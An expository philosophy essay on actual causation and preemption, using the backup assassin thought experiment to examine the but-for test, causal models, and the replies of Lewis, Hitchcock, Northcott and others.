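# Causation without counterfactual dependence: the backup assassin

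## The backup assassin and the but-for test

The backup assassin is a thought experiment in the philosophy of causation. An assassin poisons a drink, and the victim drinks it and dies. A second assassin was ready to poison the same drink if the first did not, so the victim would have died either way. Most of us would readily say that the first assassin caused the death. But it is also natural to think that a cause makes a difference, so that the effect would not have happened without it. These two thoughts conflict because the first assassin made no difference to whether the victim died. For about fifty years, philosophers have used this case and others like it to test theories of causation.

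### The story and its relatives

The poisoning version comes from Hitchcock's *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason* (2007). Assassin poisons Victim's coffee, and Victim drinks it and dies. If Assassin had not poisoned the coffee, Backup would have, and Victim would still have died. Hitchcock added that Victim would have lived if there had been no poison in the coffee, which rules out, for example, a heart attack that would have killed Victim anyway. *Three Concepts of Causation* (2007), also by Hitchcock, puts the poison in a king's drink.

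David Lewis described the structure of backup cases abstractly in *Causation* (1973), the paper that began the modern debate. An event c₁ occurs and causes e. Another event c₂ also occurs and does not cause e, but would have caused it if c₁ had been absent. Lewis asked what difference between c₁ and c₂ makes one a cause and the other not. *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs* (Hitchcock 2001) gives a concrete example. Trainee, an assassin on a first mission, is an excellent shot. Supervisor stands by to shoot Victim if Trainee loses nerve. Trainee fires and kills Victim, so Supervisor does not shoot.

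Philosophers call all of these cases "preemption" because one event brings about an outcome and prevents a backup that would otherwise have brought it about. In symmetric overdetermination, by contrast, two events each suffice for an outcome and both run to completion, as when two lethal bullets strike at the same instant. Lewis set symmetric cases aside as useless for testing a theory, for lack of any firm opinion about them. The backup assassin case is not symmetric, since the cup held only one dose of poison and Assassin put it there.

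### Which kind of causal claim is at issue

The question about Assassin concerns actual causation, the relation between two particular events when one in fact caused the other. Some writers call this "token causation" or "singular causation". General causal claims, such as "Smoking causes cancer", the example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), are about kinds of event, and can be true even if a particular smoker's tumour had another origin. Lewis pointed out that such claims are also ambiguous, since "events of this kind cause events of that kind" might mean that some event of the first kind causes some event of the second, that every event of the second kind has a cause of the first kind, or that every event of the first kind has an effect of the second.

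The backup case raises doubt only about the relation between one poisoning and one death. The general claim that poison kills people remains true however many backup assassins there are.

The question is whether Assassin's poisoning was a cause of Victim's death, not whether it was "the" cause. People often single out one cause among many, perhaps because it was unusual, wicked, or within someone's control. Lewis ignored this selection and asked only what makes an event one of the causes. Victim's decision to have a coffee may well have been another. The puzzle is that, by the but-for test, the poisoning seems not to be a cause at all.

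### The but-for test

An outcome counterfactually depends on an event if the outcome would not have occurred without the event. Under the but-for test, an event is a cause of an outcome exactly when the outcome counterfactually depends on it. The name comes from the legal question of whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct.

David Hume stated the idea in 1748 but did not develop it. In the *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* he defined a cause as an object followed by another, where all objects similar to the first are followed by objects similar to the second. He then restated this "in other words": "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". Lewis noted that the two definitions differ, since the first is about regular succession and the second is about what would have happened in a situation that never arose. Later empiricists mostly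 followed the first, because statements about unrealised situations seemed to them too obscure. In the early 1970s, logicians worked out systematic accounts of such statements, and Lewis built a theory of causation on them.

Lawyers were more willing to rely on the but-for test. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American injury law, counts conduct as a factual cause when "the harm would not have occurred absent the conduct" (quoted in the teaching collection Open Casebook). *Three Arguable Mistakes* (Robertson, 2009) describes the test as dominant in tort law because it "corresponds with our intuitive concept of causation". In 2014 the United States Supreme Court applied it to a criminal statute that lengthens a drug dealer's sentence when a customer dies. According to SCOTUSblog's *Burrage v. United States*, the Court held that the longer sentence requires the drug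 to have been a but-for cause of the death, at least when the drug was not sufficient to kill independently. In 2021 the highest court of Massachusetts kept the test as the standard for most cases, even those with several alleged causes (Garmisa, 2021). Still, the Supreme Court left open whether the test applies when the drug was sufficient to kill independently, and another section of the Restatement provides a second way for conduct to count as a factual cause. Lawyers seem to have noticed that the test can go wrong when the harm could have come about in more than one way.

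The but-for test should use only counterfactuals that don't backtrack, meaning that they don't reason from a supposed event to what would have had to come before it. In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, Lewis (1979) argued that we ordinarily keep the past as it was until shortly before the supposed event, let the event come about somehow, by a small miracle if need be, and ask what follows. On this reading, if Victim had not died, Assassin would still have poisoned the coffee, but the poison would somehow have failed to work. Someone who backtracks would conclude instead that nobody can have poisoned the coffee, so Assassin must have held back. If the test allowed that reasoning, it would count Victim's death as a cause of Assassin's poisoning the coffee.

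### A model of the case

Keeping track of what would have happened is easy with two assassins but harder in larger cases, and since about 2000 many philosophers have written cases down as causal models, a tool taken from fields such as econometrics, epidemiology and artificial intelligence. A causal model is a set of variables together with equations that determine the value of each variable from the values of others. In the simplest models, each variable represents whether an event occurs, with the value 1 if it does and 0 if it does not.

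Halpern and Hitchcock (2018), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, model the poisoning with four variables. A is 1 if Assassin poisons the drink, R is 1 if Backup is ready to poison it should that prove necessary, B is 1 if Backup does poison it, and D is 1 if Victim dies. Two of them need equations that do some work:

B = (1 − A) × R

D = max(A, B)

Under the first equation, Backup poisons the drink exactly when Backup is ready and Assassin has not already poisoned it. If A is 1, the bracket is 0 and so is B, and if A is 0, B equals R. The second equation sets D to the larger of A and B, so Victim dies if either assassin poisons the drink. This equation assumes the circumstances of this one story, including Victim's constitution, the size of the dose and the absence of an antidote, so it does not imply that poison always kills.

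Halpern and Hitchcock compare the equals signs to assignments in a programming language, which compute the right-hand side and then give the result to the variable on the left. Unlike an equation in school algebra, an assignment works in only one direction. Setting B to 1 by hand does not change A, just as moving a barometer's needle does not change the weather.

The model does not explain why Assassin took the job or why Backup was on call, so two outside factors, u₁ and u₂, determine the remaining variables, with A = u₁ and R = u₂. A setting of these factors is called a context. In the story the context is (1, 1), meaning that Assassin acts and Backup is ready. Then B = (1 − 1) × 1 = 0 and D = max(1, 0) = 1, so Assassin poisoned the drink, Backup did not, and Victim died.

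To find out what would have happened otherwise, we intervene on a variable. We set its value from outside, overriding its own equation and leaving the other equations in place. An intervention need not be a human action, and Lewis's small miracles also count. Intervening automatically satisfies the ban on backtracking. Setting D to 0 removes the equation for D but leaves A at 1, so Assassin still poisons the drink. Setting B to 1 also leaves A at 1, so if Backup had poisoned the drink, it would have held two doses.

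To apply the but-for test to Assassin's poisoning, we set A to 0 and solve the equations again. R is still 1, because Backup's readiness does not depend on what Assassin does in the model. B is now (1 − 0) × 1 = 1, so Backup steps in. D is max(0, 1) = 1, so Victim still dies. The death does not counterfactually depend on Assassin's poisoning, so by the but-for test Assassin did not cause it.

Backup's poisoning never took place, so it cannot have caused Victim's death. But Backup was ready to poison Victim, which is why Halpern and Hitchcock's model has the variable R. Hitchcock's 2007 model had only A, B and D, and B represented a poisoning that did not happen, so there was no actual event on Backup's side to test. If R is set to 0 and A is left at 1, then B = (1 − 1) × 0 = 0 and D = max(1, 0) = 1. Victim still dies of Assassin's poison, so Backup's readiness fails the but-for test too.

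| Variable | Meaning of the value 1 | Actual value | With A set to 0 | With R set to 0 | With both set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Assassin poisons the drink | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| R | Backup is ready | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Backup poisons the drink | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | Victim dies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Somebody murdered Victim, yet by the but-for test neither assassin's role caused the death. The result is even odder because the test does count some other events as causes, such as Victim's drinking the coffee. The last column of the table shows that the death depends on the two assassins jointly, since Victim would have lived if there had been neither Assassin's poison nor Backup's readiness. But this joint dependence doesn't distinguish Assassin's role from Backup's.

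The but-for test gives the wrong answer only in the context (1, 1), where both assassins are ready to act. In the context (1, 0), Backup stays at home. Setting A to 0 then leaves B at 0, so D falls to 0 and Assassin's poisoning passes the test. In the context (0, 1), Assassin loses heart while Backup is ready. Backup then poisons the drink, and both Backup's readiness and Backup's poisoning pass. Assassin does the same thing in (1, 1) as in (1, 0), but in (1, 1) the poisoning fails the test because Backup is ready to step in, even though Backup does nothing.

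Halpern and Hitchcock argue that an account of actual causation can use the equations without being circular, even though the equations already contain causal information, because a model contains information about what would happen under various interventions but no list of actual causes. Two people can agree on every entry in the table above and still disagree about whether Assassin caused the death. Hitchcock made a related point in the 2007 paper about why people ask what the actual cause was. The equations are enough to predict whether Victim will live and to work out which interventions would save Victim's life. People ask about actual causation afterwards, when they want to know whose action was responsible for the outcome.

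### What a theory has to deliver

In *Causation as Influence*, Lewis (2004) later called the event that did the causing the preempting cause, and the other event the preempted alternative, or backup. These names are still used. Lewis held that an analysis of causation has to get a case right when opinion about it is clear, and that opinion about preemption is very clear. A few philosophers would reject the common-sense verdict on Assassin in order to keep the but-for test. Most have accepted that verdict and looked for a better test.

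Such a test has to count Assassin's poisoning as a cause of the death, but not Backup's readiness. Relaxing the but-for test so that people can set Backup aside before applying it meets the first requirement. With R held at 0, changing A from 1 to 0 changes D from 1 to 0, so the poisoning counts as a cause. But if people can also set Assassin aside, by holding A at 0, then changing R from 1 to 0 changes D from 1 to 0, and Backup's readiness counts as a cause even though Backup never touched the cup. Anyone who allows Backup to be set aside but not Assassin therefore needs a reason for treating them differently.

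In this case, Assassin counts as a cause of Victim's death because the poison Victim swallowed was Assassin's. It is harder to state a general rule that covers shootings as well as poisonings and does not presuppose the notion of cause it is meant to explain.

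## The argument that a cause need not make a difference, and attempts to resist it

The backup case gives a short argument against the but-for test:

1. Assassin's poisoning of the coffee caused Victim's death.
2. Victim's death would have occurred even if Assassin had not poisoned the coffee.
3. So an event can cause an outcome that does not counterfactually depend on it.

The argument challenges only half of the but-for test, the claim that dependence is necessary for causation. Whether dependence is sufficient is a separate dispute, mostly about omissions. If neither the gardener nor the Queen waters some flowers, the flowers' death depends on both failures, but many people would call only the gardener's failure a cause.

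One genuine example is enough to show that a cause need not make a difference, no matter how many ordinary causes do. A defender of the counterfactual test therefore has to reject a premise or show that "cause" changes meaning during the argument.

### Whether this very death would have occurred

Premise 2 can be questioned because Hitchcock stipulated only that Victim would have died anyway, not that the death would have been the same event. Suppose that Assassin's poison kills Victim at noon, and that Backup would have used a slower poison that killed Victim at one o'clock. Without Assassin, Victim would still have died, but arguably that would have been a different death, in which case the actual death did depend on Assassin.

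Philosophers call an event fragile to the extent that a change in when or how it happens would make it a different event. If deaths are fragile, premise 2 is false in this version of the story, and the but-for test correctly counts Assassin's poisoning as a cause. David Coady has defended the test along these lines. In his dissertation, *Preemption and the Counterfactual Analysis of Causation* (1999), he called the search for a replacement premature. He later argued that if the first of two rock-throwers had held back, a slightly different smashing of the bottle would have occurred in place of the actual one.

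A causal model can express this reply, because Hitchcock allows the values of a variable to stand for different versions of an event. We could replace D, which represents only whether Victim dies, with a variable that has three values, for survival, death at noon and death at one o'clock. Setting A to 0 then changes the value from death at noon to death at one o'clock.

Lewis rejected the reply because it produces too many causes. Suppose that Victim ate dinner before drinking the coffee, and that the poison kills more slowly and painfully on a full stomach. Without the dinner, Victim would have died sooner and in less pain. If deaths are fragile, that would have been a different death, so the dinner was a cause of the actual one. By the same reasoning, a doctor who tries and fails to save a patient helps cause the patient's death if the treatment affects when or how the patient dies.

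Fragility also conflicts with how we normally talk about events. We say that a doctor delayed a death, which makes sense only if the same death could have come earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case of Jonathan Bennett's in which rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. We would ordinarily say that the rain caused the delay, but not that it caused the fire. The case is a problem for the view that events are fragile, and also for Lewis's later theory of influence, on which causes affect whether, when and how their effects occur.

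Extreme fragility is especially awkward in the backup case because it makes Backup a cause too. If Backup waits close to the table and warms the coffee by a tiny fraction of a degree, Victim's death differs minutely from the one that would have occurred if Backup had stayed home. Backup's waiting there then counts as a cause of the death, for a reason that has nothing to do with poison.

McDonnell (2015), in *Events and Their Counterparts*, tries to limit the fragility of events by letting context determine which merely possible events count as versions of the actual one. In his main example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a window. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's flies through the empty frame. If we had heard only that a rock broke the window, we would have had no opinion about whose throw caused it. So, McDonnell argues, the information that Suzy's rock arrived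 first entitles us to treat the breaking as just fragile enough to distinguish it from a breaking by Billy's rock. If Billy's rock was a second behind, a breaking one second later would have been a different event. The vibration from a dog's bark down the street makes far less difference than that, so the bark is not a cause.

Lewis had considered a flexible standard like this in the 1980s and called the project "not so much unfinished as unbegun". McDonnell's version handles the case of the barking dog but not, I think, the case of the dinner. If Backup would have killed Victim an hour later, and the dinner delayed the death by two hours, then the dinner made at least as much difference to the time of death as Assassin did. McDonnell accepts a result of this kind for rocks that arrive at almost the same time. If the bark affects the timing as much as Suzy's throw does, he sees no good reason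 to keep calling it irrelevant. This result is harder to accept for Bennett's rain, which delayed the fire by a month but does not seem to have caused it.

Adjusting the degree of fragility doesn't help if Backup's poison would have acted in the same way at the same moment. Broadbent (2010) raises this objection to Coady in *Causes of causes* with two examples. One, which Ned Hall credits to Stephen Yablo, is a "Smart Rock" that hits the bottle at the same moment and with the same velocity despite small differences in the throw. The other is Broadbent's own alarm clock, which goes off at seven whether he or his wife pressed the button to set it.

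The backup assassin is more like the alarm clock than like the two rocks. Assassin slips poison into Victim's coffee at ten. If Assassin had not, Backup would have slipped in the same dose of the same poison at five past. Either way, Victim drinks the coffee at eleven and dies at noon. Nothing about the time or manner of the death depends on Assassin, but it seems just as clear as before that Assassin caused it.

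A defender of fragile events could say that a death from Assassin's poison and a death from Backup's are different events because different people supplied the poison. But this makes the but-for test circular, since we would have to know what caused a death to know which death it was, and we would have to know which death it was before the test could tell us what caused it. The defender could avoid the circularity by distinguishing the deaths by the particular molecules in Victim's blood. But if events are so fragile that swapping identical molecules produces a different death, then dinners, doctors and Backup's body heat are also among the death's causes.

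The argument also works when reworded. Hitchcock treats "Assassin's poisoning the coffee caused Victim to die" as equivalent to the sentence about Victim's death, although he allows that some people may hear a difference. The reworded sentence seems just as true, and it doesn't refer to a particular death with a time and a manner. Victim would have died anyway. So the fragile-events reply works at best where Backup would have been slower or killed in a different way, and even there it adds causes that few people would accept.

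### Whether Assassin caused the death

Premise 1 is the judgement that nearly everyone shares. L. A. Paul and Ned Hall, in *Causation: A User's Guide* (2013), saw no room for explaining it away, but Northcott tries to do so in *Pre-emption cases may support, not undermine, the counterfactual theory of causation* (2021).

Northcott holds that causation is contrastive counterfactual dependence. To say that one event caused another is to say that the first, rather than some alternative, caused the second, rather than some alternative. This is true if the alternative to the effect would have occurred had the alternative to the cause occurred. In Assassin, the natural alternatives are that Assassin leaves the coffee alone and that Victim lives. Victim would still have died if Assassin had left the coffee alone, so the theory implies that the poisoning did not cause the death.

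This verdict depends on the choice of alternatives, and Northcott acknowledges that there is no single objective procedure for choosing them. If we contrast Assassin's act with the coffee staying free of poison, the act counts as a cause, because Victim would then have lived. But Backup's readiness would also count as a cause under the same contrast, so this choice of alternative does not distinguish Assassin from Backup.

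Northcott wants a simple theory mainly because scientists seem to rely on one. In a controlled experiment, they change the suspected cause, hold everything else equal and see whether the effect changes. Knowing what depends on what also tells them how to intervene. Philosophers who tried to accommodate preemption ended up with much more complicated definitions, including one by Brad Weslake that takes three pages to state. Northcott could have stipulated that "causation" means dependence, much as physicists gave "work" and "energy" technical meanings. But he expects few metaphysicians to accept this, so he tries to explain why people judge that there can be causation without dependence.

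He begins with cases in which people do not regard the preempting event as a cause. In his standard case, two meteorites fall towards a window, and the first breaks it just before the second would have. The other four are new, or new to this debate in their present form:

- **Hotel Coupon.** Fred returns an unused drinks coupon to the hotel reception. The receptionist, who has plenty of others, gives Fred's coupon to a new guest, who uses it to get a free drink.
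- **Baseball Fielder.** A batter hits a ball in the direction of the moon and a fielder catches it. Without the catch, the ball would soon have fallen to the ground.
- **War.** A country called Big has committed itself to invading a country called Little, which has ignored its ultimatum. Little attacks before Big is ready.
- **Soccer.** A professional is easily beating a 16-year-old and needs one more goal to finish the match. Thunder ends it early, and under the rules the professional wins.

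Northcott gave these stories to samples of around 40 people, who rated their agreement that the event in question was a cause (or, in the baseball case, a preventer) from 1 ("strongly agree") to 7 ("strongly disagree"). All five averages differed significantly from the neutral score of 4.

| Case | Question | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Meteorites | Did the first rock cause the window to shatter? | 2.24 |
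| Hotel Coupon | Did returning the coupon enable the guest to get a free drink? | 5.59 |
| Baseball Fielder | Did the catch prevent the ball from reaching the moon? | 5.80 |
| War | Did Little's strike cause the war? | 5.02 |
| Soccer | Did the worsening weather cause the professional's victory? | 4.62 |

According to Northcott, in each of these cases, one event leads to an outcome that something else would have brought about anyway. The cases also match in the other respects that theories of causation usually treat as relevant, such as reliable regularities and, with a possible exception for the baseball case, physical connections. If so, the reversal is a problem for every theory, and everyone has to disregard some of the judgements. Northcott would disregard the one about the meteorites. He adds that this helps only the simple counterfactual theory, because preemption cases are the ones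 it gets wrong. Rival theories would still have their own problem cases.

His explanation appeals to framing effects, in which the way a story presents a situation changes people's judgement of it. Most outcomes don't have a backup, so a useful rule of thumb is to treat an event as a cause if it would normally produce the outcome. A rock that hits a window normally makes a difference to whether the window breaks, so we also call it a cause on the rare occasion when another rock is close behind. We stop relying on the rule when the story makes it obvious that the outcome was inevitable, as when the alternative is a baseball reaching the moon. Northcott compares the judgement about the meteorites to an optical illusion, because we may be unable to shake it off even if it is false.

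He also varied four features of such stories, one at a time. The largest effect, almost 2.5 points on the scale, came from whether the preempting event produced an outcome or prevented one, with people more willing to call it a cause if it produced one. They were also somewhat more willing if there was physical contact, or if the question used "cause" instead of "enable". A setting in which the outcome seemed designed or intended had the smallest effect.

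The backup assassin case has all four features that encourage people to see a cause. Assassin's act produces a death, the poison enters Victim's body, the claim uses the word "cause", and Assassin means Victim to die. Northcott's account therefore predicts that people will confidently call the poisoning a cause. But we would expect the same confidence if the poisoning really was a cause, so their confidence can't help us choose between the two views.

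Northcott describes his evidence as preliminary. The full results are in an unpublished manuscript from 2011, and the experiments identify factors that influence judgement without testing a detailed theory of how they do so. He also concedes in a footnote that the results are consistent with the opposite interpretation, on which people are right about the meteorites and under an illusion in the other four cases. He rejects it because he thinks it fits no satisfactory general theory of causation. The case against premise 1 therefore rests on his argument from scientific practice, which the experiments allow for but do not establish.

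I also doubt that the four new cases are close enough to the meteorites. The two clearest rejections came from questions about enabling and preventing. The War and Soccer questions did use the word "cause", but their average responses were closer to neutral than the average for Meteorites, and in both stories something else stands out as a cause. Big had issued an ultimatum and committed itself to war, and the professional was far ahead before the thunder. Some respondents may have meant only that the strike or the weather was not *the* cause, and would have accepted it as one of the causes. In the baseball case, gravity pulls on the ball throughout, whereas Backup waits in reserve. The ball was never going to reach the moon, so there was no danger for the fielder to avert.

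Even if the reversals are genuine, they might show that actual causation involves more than the pattern of dependence. Halpern and Hitchcock, for example, add a standard of normality. Northcott thinks this approach might be made to fit his cases, but he would rather treat such factors as part of the psychology of causal judgement than of causation.

The drawback of rejecting premise 1 is that it implies neither assassin caused Victim's death. Northcott discusses a similar worry about two vandals who throw bricks at a window, where the first brick breaks it just before the second would have. It seems strange to deny that the first vandal is responsible. He replies that moral responsibility depends on intentions and other things as well as causation, so someone can be responsible without being a cause. That may explain why Assassin is to blame for something. But Backup also intended Victim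 to die, and on Northcott's theory neither Backup's readiness nor Assassin's poisoning caused the death. He would need some other reason to hold Assassin, and not Backup, responsible for it.

Northcott prefers to revise our concept of causation, although he says he is unsure how to weigh the costs and benefits of doing so. If dependence is what matters for intervention, one could use dependence for that purpose and still keep the judgement about Assassin.

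### Deciding what to do and saying what happened

Hitchcock proposed this kind of division in *What is the "Cause" in Causal Decision Theory?* (2013). As Baumgartner and Glynn (2013) summarise his argument in *Introduction to Special Issue on 'Actual Causation'*, backup cases refute simple counterfactual theories of many things that involve causation, including memory, dispositions and moral responsibility. For example, if people are responsible only for what they could have avoided, then someone who acts willingly is not responsible when a bystander was ready to force the same act. Hitchcock argued that backup cases do not refute a counterfactual theory of rational choice, although we might expect them to.

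The theory he had in mind is causal decision theory, which recommends choosing an act by considering what it would bring about. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, gives the simplest version, which goes back to Robert Stalnaker, Allan Gibbard and William Harper. The value of an act X is

U(X) = Σ P(if X were done, O would result) × V(O)

Here O ranges over the possible outcomes, P is the probability the agent assigns to each counterfactual, and V(O) is how much the agent values O. For each outcome, we multiply the probability by the value, and then we add up the results.

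Suppose that Assassin cares only about Victim's death, which has a value of 100, and the effort of poisoning the coffee, which has a value of −1. Assassin thinks that Backup is ready with probability r, and that Victim will survive if nobody poisons the coffee. Poisoning the coffee guarantees Victim's death, so its expected value is 100 − 1 = 99. Holding back leads to Victim's death only if Backup is ready, so its expected value is 100r. Assassin should therefore poison the coffee if r is below 0.99 and hold back if r is above 0.99. An Assassin who is certain that Backup is ready should hold back. Morality aside, this advice is sensible, and it relies only on counterfactual dependence.

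A rule that credited each act with the outcomes it would actually cause would give worse advice. It would credit poisoning the coffee with Victim's death but give holding back no such credit, because Backup's poison would then kill Victim. Assassin would therefore take the trouble to poison the coffee even when r is 1 and doing so makes no difference to whether Victim dies. Gallow discusses an example from Brian Hedden in which you want a window broken and don't care how. Someone else's rock is already about to break it. If you throw a rock too, yours will knock the other one aside and break the window. Your throw would cause what you want, but you have no reason to make the effort.

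Hedden concludes in *Counterfactual Decision Theory* (2023) that we should choose by counterfactuals, and that causal decision theory "properly so called" is a different and inferior theory. Gallow replies that the founders of causal decision theory all accepted counterfactual formulations of it, so it never recommended throwing the rock. They disagree about what the theory's name covers, but they agree on the main point for the backup case, that a rational agent goes by what would happen and not by what would count as a cause.

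Hitchcock inferred from the absence of counterexamples that the "cause" in causal decision theory is a different relation from actual causation. The decision-theoretic relation is prospective, since we use it to reason from possible acts to their results before we choose. Actual causation is retrospective, which fits his earlier point that people ask about it afterwards. Both relations can concern a single case, so the difference between them is not the difference between particular and general causal claims. Gallow similarly distinguishes influence, which determines what is under our control, from token causation, which matters for praise and blame. If you throw, you cause the window to break and ought to pay for the repair, even though whether you throw has no influence on whether it breaks.

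Likewise, Assassin's poisoning of the coffee caused Victim's death, even though Victim would have died without it. A bodyguard who can stop only one of the assassins needs to know that stopping Assassin alone will not save Victim, while a detective who arrives afterwards needs to know that the poisoning caused the death.

If "caused" means influenced, premise 1 is false and the argument fails. If it refers to actual causation, Hitchcock's distinction gives us no reason to reject either premise, and the conclusion follows. But the conclusion is then only that actual causation does not require dependence. It does not follow that no causal relation requires it. The distinction also explains why the idea that causes make a difference is so attractive, since that idea is correct about the relation we rely on when we decide what to do.

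It is less clear that the ordinary word "cause" is ambiguous. Gallow points out that we usually report influence with different verbs and a different construction, as in "whether we catch the bus affects when we arrive". Someone who said "Assassin caused the death, but it made no difference to whether Victim died" would not seem to be using one word in two senses. The confusion may be mainly among philosophers, and Gallow notes that several of them have used "causation" for what he calls influence.

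Of the three ways of resisting the argument, this one has the fewest drawbacks, since it keeps the shared judgement about Assassin and doesn't count dinners or doctors as causes of death. But it requires two causal relations where Northcott has one, and it leaves the retrospective relation without an analysis. Hitchcock had earlier doubted that a neat analysis exists, suspecting in the 2007 paper that our judgements of actual causation reflect no coherent concept, only a set of disparate and conflicting factors. If he was right, we should expect reversals like Northcott's, and a theory that fits the backup assassin may still fail in other cases.

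## Lewis's answers: chains of dependence, intrinsic processes and influence

Lewis spent much of his career looking for a counterfactual analysis that would count Assassin's poisoning, but not Backup's readiness, as a cause of Victim's death. He defended a counterfactual analysis in the second paper he wrote for his first philosophy course. According to the philosopher Beebee, who has traced his early views, he apparently didn't know about the problem of backups until he read comments on a 1958 paper of his. He published three answers to it, in 1973, 1986 and 2000.

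### Chains of dependence

In 1973, Lewis answered that a cause can be linked to its effect in several steps. He defined a causal chain as a finite series of actual events in which each event after the first counterfactually depends on the one before it. One event causes another if a chain leads from the first to the second. A chain can have a single step, so dependence is still sufficient for causation, but it is no longer necessary.

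To find a chain from Assassin to the death, we need an event in between. Suppose that Backup watches Assassin tip poison into the coffee at ten and leaves the building at once. At half past ten, Assassin's poison is still in the coffee. We can add a variable P to the model, with the value 1 if that is so and 0 if it is not:

P = A

D = max(P, B)

Backup's equation is still B = (1 − A) × R. Setting A to 0 makes P fall to 0, so the presence of this poison depends on what Assassin did. If we leave A at 1 and set P to 0, B is (1 − 1) × 1 = 0, because Backup has already left, and D is max(0, 0) = 0. So the death depends on the presence of the poison. These two steps form a chain from Assassin's poisoning to the death, so the poisoning caused the death. No chain runs from Backup to the death, because setting R to 0 in the actual situation changes nothing else in the model.

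The two steps of dependence don't make the death depend on Assassin, because they involve different imagined situations. When we suppose that the poison was missing at half past ten, we imagine that Assassin poured it and that it somehow vanished after Backup had gone. When we suppose that Assassin held back, we imagine Backup pouring poison instead. According to Collins in *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption*, the idea behind Lewis's first theory is that causation appears to be transitive, meaning that a cause of a cause of an outcome is itself a cause of the outcome, while counterfactual dependence is not.

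The second step needs the ban on backtracking. Someone who backtracks would reason that if Assassin's poison had been missing, Assassin must have held back, so Backup would have stepped in and Victim would have died anyway. Lewis replied to this objection in the 1973 paper, which he later reprinted with *Postscripts to "Causation"*. He argued that if the intermediate event had been absent, the preempting cause would still have occurred and stopped the backup, but would "somehow have failed" to produce the intermediate event. The ban is usually needed to avoid counting false causes, but Collins, Hall and Paul point out in *Counterfactuals and Causation* that in cases like this one it is also needed to recognize a true cause.

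The intermediate event has to come after Backup has stood down. If Backup had instead stayed to watch the cup, ready to act if it was clean, Backup's equation would be B = (1 − P) × R. Setting P to 0 would then make B equal 1, and Victim would still die. The intermediate event would have to be later, perhaps when Assassin's poison reaches Victim's stomach and Backup can no longer do anything. The event must also involve Assassin's poison in particular, because Victim would have swallowed some poison even without Assassin, just as a dictator with two snipers waiting for him would have had a bullet flying towards him even without the one who fired.

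### The boulder and the hiker

Defining causation by chains makes it transitive, which many philosophers find unacceptable. In Ned Hall's best-known example, a boulder comes loose above a hiker, who sees it coming, ducks and walks on unharmed. The boulder's fall caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the hiker to walk on, since otherwise the boulder would have hit the hiker. If causation is transitive, the boulder's fall caused the hiker to walk on, which seems absurd. Collins and colleagues discuss a similar case in which someone leaves a bomb outside a door and a friend of the intended victim defuses it. The bomb caused the friend to defuse it, and the defusing caused the victim to go on living, but we would hardly count the bomb as a cause of the victim's survival.

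Some apparent counterexamples are easier to dismiss. In one by Douglas Ehring, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, Jones throws potassium salts into a fire. They turn the flame purple, and the purple flame ignites something nearby, yet the salts do not seem to have caused the ignition. They changed only the flame's colour, and the colour did not ignite anything. L. A. Paul argues that the two steps therefore involve different aspects of the flame and never formed a chain. This reply does not work in the hiker's case, because the boulder causes the same act of ducking that causes the hiker to walk on.

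Lewis described cases of this kind as contests in which Black makes a threatening move, Red responds with a successful countermove, and Red wins. He accepted the conclusion that Black's move causes Red's victory, although he admitted to some ambivalence. He offered three explanations of why we resist saying so. First, Black's move may have prevented an earlier victory for Red, and we wrongly assume that it can't have prevented one version of the victory while causing another. Second, moves like Black's generally help Black, and we confuse this tendency with what happened on this occasion. Third, we notice that the move made no difference, since Red would have won without it.

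Lewis replied to that last source of resistance that anyone who accepts preemption has already learned that a cause need not make a difference. This is a fair point against someone who says that Assassin caused the death but rejects the boulder merely because the hiker would have walked on without it. But without Assassin, Victim dies only because somebody else supplies the poison, whereas without the boulder, the hiker walks on without anything taking the boulder's place. The boulder did nothing for the hiker except bring about a defence against itself. Collins calls such an event a self-countering threat, and one can deny that self-countering threats are causes while still accepting that Assassin caused the death.

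Lewis also appealed to the practice of historians, who trace a series of events and conclude that the earliest caused the latest. They could not easily do without this method, because it is hard to know how the distant past would have gone if one event had been different. Collins and colleagues add that ordinary people justify causal claims in the same way. If only some chains transmit causation, we would apparently have to examine every link before drawing a conclusion. That would be seriously inconvenient, but it does not show that every chain transmits causation. Stephen Yablo, in *Advertisement for a Sketch of an Outline of a Proto-Theory of Causation*, argues that the difficulty arises only because Lewis introduced chains to handle preemption. If another device can handle backups, we need not say that the boulder helped the hiker on the way.

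### Late preemption

The appeal to chains of dependence also fails in some cases of preemption. In the standard version of one story, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it just before Billy's arrives. Suzy's throw causes the shattering, and Billy's does not.

The shattering does not depend on Suzy's throw, since Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later. No intermediate event completes a chain of dependence between them either. When Suzy's rock is halfway to the bottle, its presence there depends on her throw, but the shattering does not depend on its presence. If it had vanished in mid-air, Billy's rock would still have been on its way. The same is true at every later point until the bottle breaks.

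Lewis called this "late preemption" and contrasted it with the "early preemption" of the backup assassin. In early preemption, something stops the backup before the effect occurs, so for a time the effect depends on the main process alone. In late preemption, the backup is still under way when the effect occurs, and only the effect prevents the backup from finishing.

The assassins' story becomes a case of late preemption if Backup does not wait to see what Assassin does. Suppose Backup gives Victim a slow poison at breakfast that will kill at one o'clock. Assassin's poison kills Victim at noon, while Backup's is still in Victim's blood. Removing Assassin's poison at any time before noon would not have saved Victim's life. The 1973 theory therefore implies that Assassin did not cause the death, which is as implausible here as in the original story. Lewis could not consistently reply that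 a death at one o'clock would have been a different death, because he had rejected such fragile events.

### Quasi-dependence

In 1986 Lewis tentatively proposed solving the problem by comparing the actual case with one in which Suzy throws her rock in exactly the same way, under the same laws of nature, but Billy is absent. In that second case, the shattering depends on her throw. What happens between her hand and the bottle is the same in both cases, apart from negligible effects such as the gravitational pull of Billy's rock. Lewis thought that whether a process is causal should be intrinsic to it, depending only on the process itself and the laws. So if Suzy's throw is a cause when Billy is absent, it should also be a cause when he is present.

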